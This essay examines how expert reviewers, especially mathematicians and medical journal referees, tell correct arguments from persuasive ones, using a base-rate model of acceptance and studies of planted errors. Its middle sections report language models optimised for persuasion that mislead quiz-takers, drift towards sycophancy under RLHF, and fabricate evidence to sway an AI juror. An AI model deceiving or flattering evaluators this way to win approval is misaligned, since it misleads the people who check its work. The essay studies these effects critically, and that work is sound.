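# How expert reviewers tell correct arguments from persuasive ones, and whether review holds up when arguments are optimised to persuade

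## What a reviewer judges and what persuasion does to the verdict

Journals, conferences and funding bodies ask expert reviewers, called referees in mathematics, to judge work before other people rely on it. Reviewers seldom repeat the work. They decide whether the conclusion follows by reading a text whose author wants it to pass. Language models now write or polish many of these texts, and developers can train the models on what readers approve of.

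An old theorem gives a small example of the difficulty. There are infinitely many prime numbers, and a plain argument for this runs as follows:

> Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides it. Every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor. So some prime is missing from the list.

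Here is a more fluent one:

> As Euclid saw over two thousand years ago, the primes supply their own successors. Multiply the first few primes together, add 1, and a new prime appears every time: 2 + 1 = 3, 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 211, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 + 1 = 2,311. The recipe never runs out, and so neither do the primes.

The fluent version has a famous name and five correct worked cases, but it also falsely claims that multiplying the first n primes together and adding 1 always gives a prime. With the next prime, 13, included, the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

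An argument is correct if its steps support its conclusion, and persuasive if it makes a given reader accept that conclusion. It can be either one without the other. The fluent version is incorrect, even though its conclusion is true, because it claims that a new prime appears every time. That claim is a key step, meaning a step that is not routine and that the argument needs to reach its conclusion. A referee who already knows the theorem might accept the argument because the conclusion is true, and the error then causes harm later, when someone uses the method to generate primes. Euclid's name, the worked cases and the confident tone are surface cues, which are features that can sway a reader without bearing on correctness.

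Philosophers make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* distinguishes argument as a product, which may be valid or sound, from argument as an activity, which may be persuasive. For research papers, *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) separates the research logic from the rhetoric around it. Psychologists of persuasion have often failed to keep correctness and persuasiveness apart. According to *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, they frequently label an argument "strong" because a pretest audience had favourable thoughts about it. It is then circular to report that strong arguments persuade better, an objection that *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) relays. Correctness therefore has to be judged by a standard other than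 the audience's reaction.

Correct arguments do tend to be more persuasive than incorrect ones. Someone who understands a proof usually finds it easier to explain, and a writer whose argument has a hole has to work to hide it. In experiments that set argument quality by independent criteria, better arguments have mostly won more agreement, though not in every population. So a reader can reasonably treat being convinced as some evidence that an argument is correct, as long as authors put most of their effort into being right.

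Fluency and confidence stop being sensible signs of correctness once an argument is optimised for acceptance, because an incorrect argument can acquire them about as easily as a correct one. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans* (2025), people took an online quiz for a reward while either a human with a financial incentive or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether its assigned answer was right or wrong. It raised the quiz-takers' accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones.

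### The reviewer as a test

A reviewer, like a medical test, makes two kinds of error. Let s be the true acceptance rate, the share of correct arguments that the reviewer passes. Let f be the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect arguments that the reviewer passes (some papers call it the false positive rate). Readers of published work care about something else, namely how likely an accepted argument is to be correct, and this depends also on p, the share of submitted arguments that are correct. Correct arguments that pass make up ps of all submissions and incorrect ones that pass make up (1 − p)f, so the chance is:

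ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 arguments, of which 300 are correct (p = 0.3), and accepts 240 of the correct ones (s = 0.8). If the reviewer also accepts 140 of the 700 incorrect ones (f = 0.2), 63% of the 380 accepted arguments are correct. If f rises to 0.4 and s stays the same, the reviewer accepts 280 incorrect arguments and the share of accepted arguments that are correct falls to 46%, so an accepted argument is more likely to be wrong than right.

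*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies this calculation to statistical findings, with a study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) as s and its significance threshold as f. Its most extreme example is a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten matter. Even in a respectable study, with 60% power and the usual 5% threshold, a variant that barely crosses the threshold has only about a 12 in 10,000 chance of mattering, because p was only about 1 in 10,000 before the study.

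Ioannidis also included a term for bias, the share of would-be negative results that end up as positive ones, which applies fairly well to persuasion. Suppose good prose gets a reviewer to accept a quarter of the arguments they would otherwise reject, correct and incorrect alike. In the example above, s rises only from 0.8 to 0.85, because few correct arguments were being rejected. But f doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance that an accepted argument is correct falls from 63% to 48%. Persuasion can therefore make a reviewer's acceptance less reliable even when it is no more likely to reverse the rejection of an incorrect argument than of a correct one.

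Repeated submission has a similar effect. If a stricter reviewer passes an incorrect argument with probability 0.1, and an author submits ten incorrect arguments for the same claim, each judged independently, then all ten fail with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, and at least one passes with probability 65%. Authors with correct arguments gain much less from trying again, since most of them succeed the first time. Suppose 30% of claims have a correct argument behind them (p = 0.3) and the reviewer passes a correct argument with probability 0.8 (s = 0.8). If every author gets ten attempts instead of one, and needs only one acceptance, the share of successful claims with a correct argument behind them falls from 77% to 40%.

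Independence is a strong assumption, but reviewers do differ enough that resubmitting can help a persistent author. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions through two separate committees. *Arbitrariness of peer review* (François, 2015) reports that a paper accepted by one committee had a 60% chance of rejection by the other. If both committees had chosen papers at random, at the same overall acceptance rate of 22.5%, that chance would have been 77.5%. The verdicts evidently depended in good part on which committee gave them, but these numbers can't be used to estimate s or f, because nobody had an independent list of the sound papers.

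Reviewers can also share a weakness. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. (A judge is whoever decides in an experiment, expert or not, human or machine.) When reviewers share a weakness, making ten attempts with much the same flaw raises the chance of success by less than the 65% calculation suggests. But a second or third opinion also protects less, because an argument that exploits the shared weakness gets past nearly every reviewer.

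Computer code allows a direct test of whether repeated attempts get faulty work past a checker, because a program is easy to check twice. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write programs repeatedly until one passed a basic set of automatic tests, then ran a larger hidden set to find faults the basic tests had missed. Most of the extra attempts were on harder problems, where a passing program was more likely to be faulty. When the researchers counted faulty programs as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Passing programs from weaker models were also faulty more often than those from stronger models, so a checker's error rate on work from one source does not carry over to work from another.

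Iyengar proves in general that, for a given task and a checker with fixed error rates, success cannot exceed the limit given by the acceptance formula, however many attempts are made. The only exception is a checker with f = 0, and Stroebl and colleagues give proof-checking software as an example.

### Rewriting, selecting, training

Optimisation for persuasiveness means rewriting or selecting arguments, or training a model to produce them, so that more readers accept them, with no separate reward for correctness. In rewriting, the mildest form, an author or a model working for the author improves the wording of one argument, guided by a general idea of what readers like. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls this task "transsuasion".

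Even a change as mild as rewriting can make a surface cue unreliable. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints and used word patterns in the abstracts to detect help from a language model. More complex writing (longer sentences and words) went with a higher chance of publication among papers without such help, but a lower chance among papers with it. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

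The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect, and their detector almost certainly misses model-written text that authors have edited heavily. The study also measures quality by publication or review score, which reflect the reviewers' own verdict, so it is weak evidence about correctness. It is mildly reassuring about reviewers, since complex prose from a model does not seem to have helped papers get accepted.

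Selecting among drafts is a stronger way to optimise for persuasion, because a verdict, or a prediction of one, decides which draft the reader sees. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move a person's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot produced at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move opinion most. On two open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points.

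Both effects are small, and the selection did even less for the commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies varied less. The effects seem to arise because people found detail convincing. The most persuasive conversations contained the largest number of checkable claims, and chatbots that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. Falsehood itself did not appear to help, since a model told outright to use fabricated information became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. The participants were members of the British public discussing politics, and they had no duty to check anything, so the size of the effect on an expert reviewer is unknown.

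Training on verdicts changes the writer itself, rather than only selecting among its drafts. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good examples. People then compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the original model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process rewards correctness only as far as raters notice it, and *The Polite Liar* argues that raters tend to reward fluency and confidence and mark down admissions of uncertainty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in such preferences makes the trained model more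 prone to uncritical agreement. In tests reported in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating above 80%, and misleading language became more frequent.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model almost purely to persuade. The model played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, working from a fixed list of evidence. Another model played the juror and stated its probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability, plus a minor term for correct formatting. Against an initially sceptical juror, 100 steps of training raised the average shift in probability from 0.49 to 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

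Honest methods such as logical appeals were also associated with large shifts in belief, but the reward did not depend on whether an argument was honest, and training drifted towards whatever was easiest to find. When the same version of the model judged fabrications from different stages of training, it found the later ones easier to recognise. The prosecutor had learned to persuade this particular juror, apparently without needing subtle fabrications. The experiment does not show whether a more careful judge would have stopped the crude fabrications or led the prosecutor to make better ones.

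### What it takes for review to survive

Review holds up if s stays well above f as the effort put into persuasion grows. In the running example, with p = 0.3 and s = 0.8, accepted arguments are more often right than wrong only while f stays below about 0.34. A single measurement of f is weak evidence that review holds up, because f may change as that effort increases from a light rewrite to training on the reviewer's own decisions.

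A reviewer might respond to the pressure by becoming suspicious of everything, and so reject more correct arguments too. If s falls to 0.4 and f to 0.1, an accepted argument is still correct 63% of the time, but the reviewer now rejects 60% of correct arguments. Review can also become less reliable because the submissions get worse. If s stays at 0.8 and f at 0.2 but many weak submissions push p down to 0.1, only 31% of accepted arguments are correct, even though no reviewer has become worse at the job.

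Measuring either rate requires ground truth, meaning an answer known independently of the reviewer. A quiz has an answer key, and an experimenter who plants an error in a manuscript knows where it is, but real submissions seldom come with ground truth. Results from one setting also may not apply in another. Experts who can find errors in a colleague's paper may miss them in machine-written work, where the errors may be unfamiliar. Finding errors in ordinary machine-written work does not show that the same experts could find them in work optimised to win their approval.

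The stakes are higher when people must judge AI work that they could not have produced. A referee who doubts a lemma can usually try to prove it, and that attempt doesn't depend on the author's prose. A referee who can't attempt the proof must either check the text line by line or trust it.

Checking an argument line by line is much slower than generating one. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that researchers posted between 36% and 60% more preprints, depending on the archive, after they began using the language models of 2023 and early 2024. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical treatment of discovery by AI, concludes that verification limits progress when checking a candidate takes much more effort than generating one. In its model, undetected mistakes also do lasting harm, because the system learns from its archive of accepted results and then produces more mistakes like them.

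## Mathematicians checking proofs

Mathematics ought to be the easiest field to check an argument in, because a proof should contain everything a reader needs to reach the conclusion, whereas a biology paper describes experiments its referee never saw. In practice, authors leave out the steps they consider routine, because a proof with every step written out would be too long to follow. (Formal proofs, which a computer program checks, do include every step, but most published papers don't come with one.) A reader checking an ordinary proof therefore has to judge whether each missing step really is routine, and often has to supply it.

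### A flawed proof, step by step

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, watched eight mathematicians read short arguments and decide whether they were valid. He had written one of the arguments himself, with an error in it. It concerns the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13, 17 and 29, and runs roughly as follows:

> Suppose there are only finitely many such primes. Multiply them together, add 4, and call the result a. Each prime on the list leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so their product does too, and so does a. Every number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime divisor that leaves remainder 1. But no prime on the list divides a, because each divides the product and none divides 4. This is a contradiction, so there are infinitely many such primes.

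Readers usually start with the overall plan. Here the author assumes that the list is finite and builds a number meant to require another prime of the same kind, much as Euclid did for primes in general. That plan is legitimate. A reader could have stopped here if the author had assumed the theorem along the way.

The reader then looks for the key step. Most of the lines are routine, but the contradiction depends on the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 has a prime divisor leaving remainder 1. Without it, the prime divisors of *a* might all leave remainder 3.

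For each inference, the reader also asks what general rule allows it. Researchers on proof call this rule the warrant. The warrant for concluding that no prime on the list divides a is that a prime which divides one number but not another can't divide their sum. Some warrants need a short sub-proof. For example, a reader can confirm that the product of the listed primes leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 by writing: (4j + 1)(4k + 1) = 4(4jk + j + k) + 1.

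A similar sub-proof fails for the key step. Every odd prime leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and the claim is false because primes that leave remainder 3 can multiply to give a number that leaves remainder 1, since (4j + 3)(4k + 3) = 4(4jk + 3j + 3k + 2) + 1. The smallest counterexample is 3 × 3 = 9, and 3 × 7 = 21 is another.

A reader might prefer to test the claim on examples. Of the twelve numbers from 5 to 49 that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, eight satisfy the claim and four (9, 21, 33 and 49) do not. A reader who tried one of these at random would miss the error two times in three. Testing the whole construction works better, because the claim fails both when the list contains only 5, which makes a equal to 9, and when it contains 5 and 13, which makes a equal to 69, or 3 × 23.

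Readers also compare a result with what they already know. Here the theorem is true, so that comparison is falsely reassuring, and comparing the method is more useful. A number theorist may remember that much the same trick works for primes that leave remainder 3, but that the standard proof for remainder 1 uses a different number, formed by doubling the product of the listed primes, squaring the result and adding 1. A known theorem guarantees that every prime divisor of that number leaves remainder 1. Experts' use of the harder construction suggests that the easier one doesn't work.

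### What the eight mathematicians did

Weber's participants were research-active professors at a regional university in the southern United States. None was a number theorist, although number theory mattered to the research of three of them. They thought aloud while reading eight arguments. Weber presented four as the work of students in an introductory course on proof and four as submissions to an expository journal. The journal submissions took longer, and only two participants finished all four.

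Seven of the eight mathematicians checked a proof's plan before its individual lines. One student argument was supposed to show that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n, and it began by writing n as 3m. All eight rejected it because it assumed the conclusion.

All eight also rejected the flawed proof about primes and another flawed student argument, so the 24 verdicts on these three arguments included no false acceptances. This is good evidence that experts can find errors in short proofs near their own field when someone asks them to look. It is weaker evidence about how often they miss them, because a reviewer with a false acceptance rate of 10% would still get all 24 verdicts right about 8% of the time, even if the verdicts were independent.

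The mathematicians were less sure about correct arguments. One rejected a valid student proof because its first three lines were awkward. Only four of the eight firmly accepted a proof about odd perfect numbers, adapted from one in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. Three couldn't decide, and one called it probably valid.

The eight mathematicians disagreed most about a five-line student argument that went from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3" without giving a reason. The missing reason is a standard theorem, that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors, and all eight supplied it themselves. Five still rejected the argument, mostly with reservations, two accepted it, and one said it depended on what the course had covered. None had overlooked anything, but they disagreed about what a student was entitled to leave out.

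In all, the participants judged 225 individual steps. They accepted 122 without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide on 6. In the other 77 cases they had doubts at first and then accepted the step, for the following reasons:

| How the reader settled the doubt | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an informal reason | 33 | 3 is prime, so if it divides n × n it must divide n |
| Wrote a sub-proof | 15 | Squared 2k + 1 to show that odd squares leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 |
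| Saw from one example why the step always holds | 7 | Listed the divisors of 8 and noticed that they pair up around its square root |
| Looked for a counterexample and found none | 6 | Tried to find a number that is not a power of 2 times an odd number |
| Noticed a pattern in several examples | 4 | Squared 5, 6, 7 and 8 and looked at the remainders |
| Checked a single example | 2 | Worked out 3² + 1 = 10 and accepted a claim about all even powers of 3 |
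| Other | 10 | |

The mathematicians resolved only 15 of their 77 doubts with a sub-proof. They accepted some steps because a few examples fit, though no mathematician would accept a theorem on that basis. Weber suggests that they may have seen how to turn their examples into a proof, or that they wanted only a high degree of confidence before reading on. Both are plausible, and the second implies that a false step can pass if it holds in most of the cases a reader is likely to try.

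Participants responded to unfamiliar material in opposite ways. One said he could trust his intuition about the flow of an argument in his own field, but had to check every step elsewhere. Another said he would probably just believe a published proof in a field he didn't know.

### Reading published proofs, and agreeing about them

Mathematicians don't always check published proofs for correctness. For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine tenured professors at a large research university. Six said they sometimes read published proofs to find out whether they were correct, though a few of these may have been thinking of refereeing. Two said they didn't, one because he assumed that a proof in a journal was right. All nine read proofs for ideas they could use. The researchers distinguish three ways of reading a proof: relying on the authority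 of others who have read it, going through it line by line, and examining it in larger modules.

Authority was not enough for one of the nine, who said he would be "psychologically disabled" from using a result if he couldn't follow its proof, even if someone he respected immensely believed it.

Researchers have not settled how far mathematicians agree about whether a proof is valid. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, summarise two studies with different results. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) found that mathematicians disagreed about several short arguments, and that applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept a given argument. Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong agreement on the ordinary ones, but disagreement over a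 proof that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer. Many participants considered these two proofs untypical and expected colleagues to disagree with their judgements.

The studies are compatible if most disagreement is about standards of proof. Two readers of a visual proof may both understand what the picture shows and still differ on whether a picture can justify a step. That kind of disagreement does little to hinder catching errors. But readers who agree can still be wrong, since they may all miss the same error.

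### How referees read

Journals usually ask one person to check the proofs in a paper. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and on 100 technical reports on correctness and 120 quick opinions on importance. Interviewees said they spent about eight to ten hours on an average paper, and some had spent 50 hours or more on a single one. One said a second technical report would waste time by duplicating the first. Editors ask for more than one mainly at top journals or for especially noteworthy results.

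Many of the mathematicians said they did not read proofs line by line. One said he looked for the skeleton of the argument, separated the steps he could do himself from those he had no idea how to do, and spent his time on the second group. Another said that for a well-known problem he might open a 70-page paper at page 37, because he had worked on the problem and knew where the difficulty had to be. A third had read the first part of a 34-page paper very carefully and believed the second part because it was plausible.

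Referees slow down when a result looks too strong for the methods used to get it, or when a small lemma doesn't fit with what they know from other papers. They also slow down when an author who has been explaining every detail suddenly becomes vague.

Referees find gaps more often than clear mistakes. A gap is a place where the referee can't see how one line leads to the next. The author can usually fill it, but neither knows in advance whether that will work. When Andrew Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's last theorem, one of the referees, Nick Katz, emailed him questions, most of which Wiles answered easily. One exposed a fundamental flaw, which Wiles eventually repaired. Katz had missed the flaw earlier, when he listened to Wiles lecture on the proof. He found it when he read the proof as a referee and asked for a reason at each point he couldn't follow.

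Greiffenhagen reports cases in which a referee couldn't point to a mistake but remained unconvinced by a proof that its author still believed. One editor couldn't get anyone to comment on a paper, and learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but hadn't yet found anything wrong with it. Journals can reject a proof that no one has refuted, which is a safeguard but also means that some correct proofs wait a long time for acceptance.

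Editors differ on how much checking they expect from referees. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent questions to 27 editors and received 13 replies. Of the eleven who answered the question about checking, six wanted the referee to check all proofs in detail and five wanted some checked. One of the six added that, realistically, he was happy with some. On average, the editors thought only 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. The sample is tiny, and the figure is the editors' impression of referees' diligence rather than a measured error rate.

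Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found the same selective reading. As referees, they compared a proof with what they already knew, asked whether each intermediate result seemed reasonable and provable with the tools in use, and checked only the surprising parts line by line. She still defends using a single referee to judge validity. She writes that published proofs often contain minor errors but seem rarely to contain irreparable ones.

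Data on agreement between referees give the defence some support, since a second referee who nearly always agrees with the first adds little. Geist and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One mathematics conference scored 0.78. Seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where results are also theorems, scored between 0.20 and 0.56, and the average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13. However, the referees were judging whether to accept a paper, so their verdicts reflect how interesting they found it as well as whether they thought it was right. Some computer science conferences also let referees say that they had not checked the details.

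The defence is convincing for honest errors, which tend to occur where the mathematics is hard and an expert will look, but less so for errors that look routine. A second referee helps little if they skip the same plausible lemma, and the claim that serious errors are rare depends on someone having found the ones that exist.

Many errors are found only after acceptance, when someone tries to use the result. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees was supervising a doctoral student whose finished theorem could not be true, and they traced the problem to a published paper the student had relied on. Another withdrew his own paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae*, one of the most selective journals, after finding a serious mistake while correcting the printer's proofs. The referee had missed the mistake. The theorem was true, and someone else proved it two years later.

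People who use a result are good at finding errors in it because they apply it to cases its author never considered. Unused results don't get this check, and several interviewees accepted that errors in neglected papers may remain indefinitely.

### The author's name

Most mathematics journals tell the referee who wrote the paper, although the American Mathematical Society began hiding authors' names at two of its journals in 2022. Greiffenhagen's interviewees readily admitted that the name affects how carefully they read. New authors get more scrutiny because they have no track record. Referees may also trust established authors less when they write in a new area or have a reputation for sloppy papers.

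The acceptance formula shows why this can be sensible. Suppose 90% of one author's papers are correct, and a referee passes 80% of correct papers and 20% of incorrect ones. Then 97% of that author's accepted papers are correct. If the referee checks less carefully and passes 40% of incorrect papers, the figure drops only to 95%. In the earlier example, where only 30% of submissions were correct, the same change lowered it from 63% to 46%. A referee with limited time does better to spend it on authors with weaker records.

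Relying on an author's reputation to save work is safe only if the paper lives up to it. One editor described the difficult case as a technical paper in which a very good mathematician sets out to prove something everyone believes, but the proof contains a deep and subtle mistake. The author's name and the plausible conclusion both encourage the referee to check less carefully. Geist and colleagues quote an interview with a mathematician who said that when he didn't understand a step in a 50-page paper by a famous author, he would wonder whether the fault was his own, and he tended to believe the paper.

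Trust in the author can also change how a reader handles a doubtful step. Four of Weber's eight participants said they were quicker to assume such a step was wrong if a student had written it, and would work harder to make sense of it in a colleague's proof. That effort may expose an error, since a reader who tries to justify the key step in the flawed proof about primes will probably come across 3 × 3 = 9. But a reader may instead merely find a reason to believe the step, which repairs the argument only in his own head, and then pass the text unchanged.

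Davies and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that varied the supposed author of a proof. Nine mathematicians read three short proofs with some details missing and were told that a colleague had presented them in a lecture. They generally approved of the proofs, but were more critical when they saw them again as the work of a student. One said she had read the colleague's version assuming it would be "correct and good".

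The proofs had gaps but no errors, so the experiment doesn't show that a respected name makes mathematicians miss mistakes. Everyone also saw the colleague's version first, so some of the extra criticism may have come from reading the proof a second time. Part of the difference is reasonable, because a student has to show that they can fill the gap, while a lecturer may leave it for the class to think about.

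Geist and colleagues retell a higher-stakes case from the history of economics. In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu submitted a theorem on economic equilibrium to the journal *Econometrica*. An editor chose the mathematician Cecil Phipps to check the mathematics thoroughly, and Phipps objected strongly to publication. The editors accepted the paper anyway, relying on a report of a few lines with four typographical corrections and on detailed comments from an associate editor who had decided against a thorough check of the mathematics. Economists soon accepted the theorem, so the editors' decision turned out well, but the checking in these reports doesn't explain that outcome.

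### Can the text do all the work?

Ideally, a reader of a proof would not need to trust anyone. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, argues that mathematicians expect a proof to be transferable, meaning that a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem using only the proof and what they already know.

Easwaran introduced transferability to explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs but accept proofs that are incomplete, very long or partly done by computer. In one probabilistic test of whether a large number is prime, the author picks smaller numbers at random and does a calculation with each. If the large number is not prime, each calculation has at least a three in four chance of revealing it, so the number has less than a one in a trillion chance of passing 20 rounds. A reader can repeat the calculations but can't confirm that the author chose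 the numbers at random. The author could have tried hundreds and reported only the 20 that gave the desired answer. The proof is not transferable because it persuades only readers who trust the author.

Published proofs often fall short of this ideal. *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* (2023) points out that mathematicians accept some proofs containing real errors, provided that experts could correct them without significant new mathematics. One example is Camille Jordan's proof that a closed curve which doesn't cross itself divides the plane into exactly two regions. Mathematicians long thought the proof was hopeless, but many now regard its flaws as modest. Another is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns three-dimensional shapes. Groups who worked through his papers found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but could repair them all with his own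 methods.

A proof isn't transferable if it has an error that takes real thought to repair, because its text and ordinary background knowledge are not enough to convince a reader. *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* concludes that mathematicians apply a looser standard, which it calls corrigibility. The proof must be right in outline, and the community must be able to repair any errors. This standard keeps one part of Easwaran's ideal, that a competent reader must be able to check every step in principle. The probabilistic proof still fails, because no reader can check that the choice was random.

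It can be hard to say which proofs meet the looser standard. An expert could correct the flawed proof about primes by replacing the number a and citing a known theorem. But this replaces the key step entirely, and Weber's eight readers were surely right to call the argument invalid.

There are practical reasons for the looser standard. Refereeing is already slow, with a median wait of more than a year and a half at some leading journals in 2020, and important results get further scrutiny as people use them. But a referee may then pass a proof on the expectation that somebody could repair any undiscovered faults. That expectation rests largely on how plausible the argument looks and on the author's record, so the looser standard makes it easier for a persuasive but incorrect argument to pass than transferability would.

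### Which checks depend on the prose

The author's writing has the least effect on a check when readers construct a sub-proof or counterexample themselves. Asking for the warrant, the rule that justifies a step, works nearly as well, though an author can offer a false rule that sounds familiar.

Examples are useful when the reader picks them, but those the author supplies, such as the five worked cases in the fluent version of Euclid's argument, are much closer to a surface cue. Comparing a result with what is already known does check content, but it tests the theorem more than the argument, so it won't catch a bad proof of a true theorem.

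The author's name and the journal's prestige are surface cues, though they are informative as long as reputations are accurate. The change in detail that makes referees suspicious is also a surface cue. It works because human authors often write differently about a step they are unsure of. Rewriting can remove this difference without fixing the step.

Readers save the more reliable checks for steps that arouse doubt, so those checks depend on a less reliable one. Weber's participants passed, without comment, more than half of the steps they judged, and referees skip whole sections that look routine. None of Greiffenhagen's interviewees suggested that authors left gaps on purpose to get a doubtful step past the referee, and selective reading is reasonable as long as authors don't do this. An author who was trying to hide an error would make the key step look routine. Weber came close to this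 when he introduced his false claim with the word "Note", as if it were obvious. All eight mathematicians still rejected the proof, but they had nine lines to read, and a referee may have fifty pages.

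## Journal reviewers tested with altered manuscripts

Medical journals have run tests like Weber's with whole papers and hundreds of reviewers, and the typical reviewer missed most of the planted errors.

Medicine suits such tests because many of its papers report randomised controlled trials, which follow a standard plan. Researchers randomly choose which patients get a treatment, so that the treated and untreated groups should otherwise be alike, and then compare results. The ways this plan can go wrong are well known, so an experimenter can add one of these flaws to a published report and know what a reviewer should find.

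### Errors planted in trial reports

The largest test took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, as part of a trial of reviewer training. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of randomised trials, all on ways of organising clinical work, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. They sent the first report to 607 of the journal's reviewers, with the usual guidance and a three-week deadline. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study.

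Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in this first report. The second and third reports followed over the next several months, after some reviewers had received training. The team reported averages of 2.71 and 3.0 for these in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each report, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a paper about predatory publishers, so bad luck can't explain the low averages.

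Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three reports. Randomisation is biased when something other than chance could influence who got which treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. This pattern is plausible, because randomisation is probably the first thing anyone learns to check in a randomised trial, and the researchers describe how they did it in the methods section. Spotting an error of context usually requires comparing the paper with something outside it.

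Two earlier experiments gave similar results. For *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (1998), Godlee and colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish. They approached 420 reviewers and received 221 reports. The average reviewer commented on about two of the errors. Nobody mentioned more than five, and 16% mentioned none.

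In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) invented a manuscript about a migraine treatment, with ten major errors and 13 minor ones, and sent it to reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 203 of whom responded. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who wanted revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusion. This is more worrying than the number of errors they missed, because a reviewer's main task is to decide whether the conclusion follows.

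### Missed errors and wrong verdicts

A reviewer can miss most of the errors in a bad paper and still reject it. Schroter and colleagues thought their altered papers were poor enough to reject, and most reviewers agreed. On the first paper, 70% of those who went on to complete a later review recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who dropped out. The false acceptance rate was therefore at most 30% in the first group and 42% in the second, because reviewers who didn't recommend rejection could have asked for major revisions instead of accepting the paper.

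The error counts may also understate what reviewers noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care health sciences at Oxford, reviewed for the eight-error experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, which they never requested. She is sure that many others did the same, writing a quick paragraph to "hole the paper below the waterline" before returning to their own work. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had enough to condemn the paper.

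Greenhalgh is right that the three flaws she reported are a poor measure of how many she could have found. But stopping early should mostly affect reviewers who reject a paper. Those who ask for revisions have found nothing they consider fatal, so they have good reason to keep listing problems for the author to fix. If early stopping were the main cause of the low counts, these reviewers should have reported more errors than those who rejected the paper, but they reported fewer in both the *BMJ* trial and Baxt's experiment.

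Readers also miss errors when finding them is the whole task. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions an experiment in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report, even though the researchers had told them to look. Some of the discrepancies were impossible percentages. In a group of 200 patients, for example, 34.7% would be 69.4 people. Most readers evidently don't check this arithmetic as they read. The experiment is less informative about how well reviewers judge methods, which depends more on expertise.

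The rejection rates in these trials probably make review look better than it is, because the papers contained so many errors. Schroter and colleagues note that the *BMJ* wouldn't usually send its reviewers anything so bad. Suppose a reviewer notices each major error independently with probability 0.29, the average on the first paper. The reviewer then has about a 5% chance of missing all nine major errors, but a 71% chance of missing the error in a paper that has only one. A paper that is sound except for one false key step is therefore much more likely to get through than these manuscripts were.

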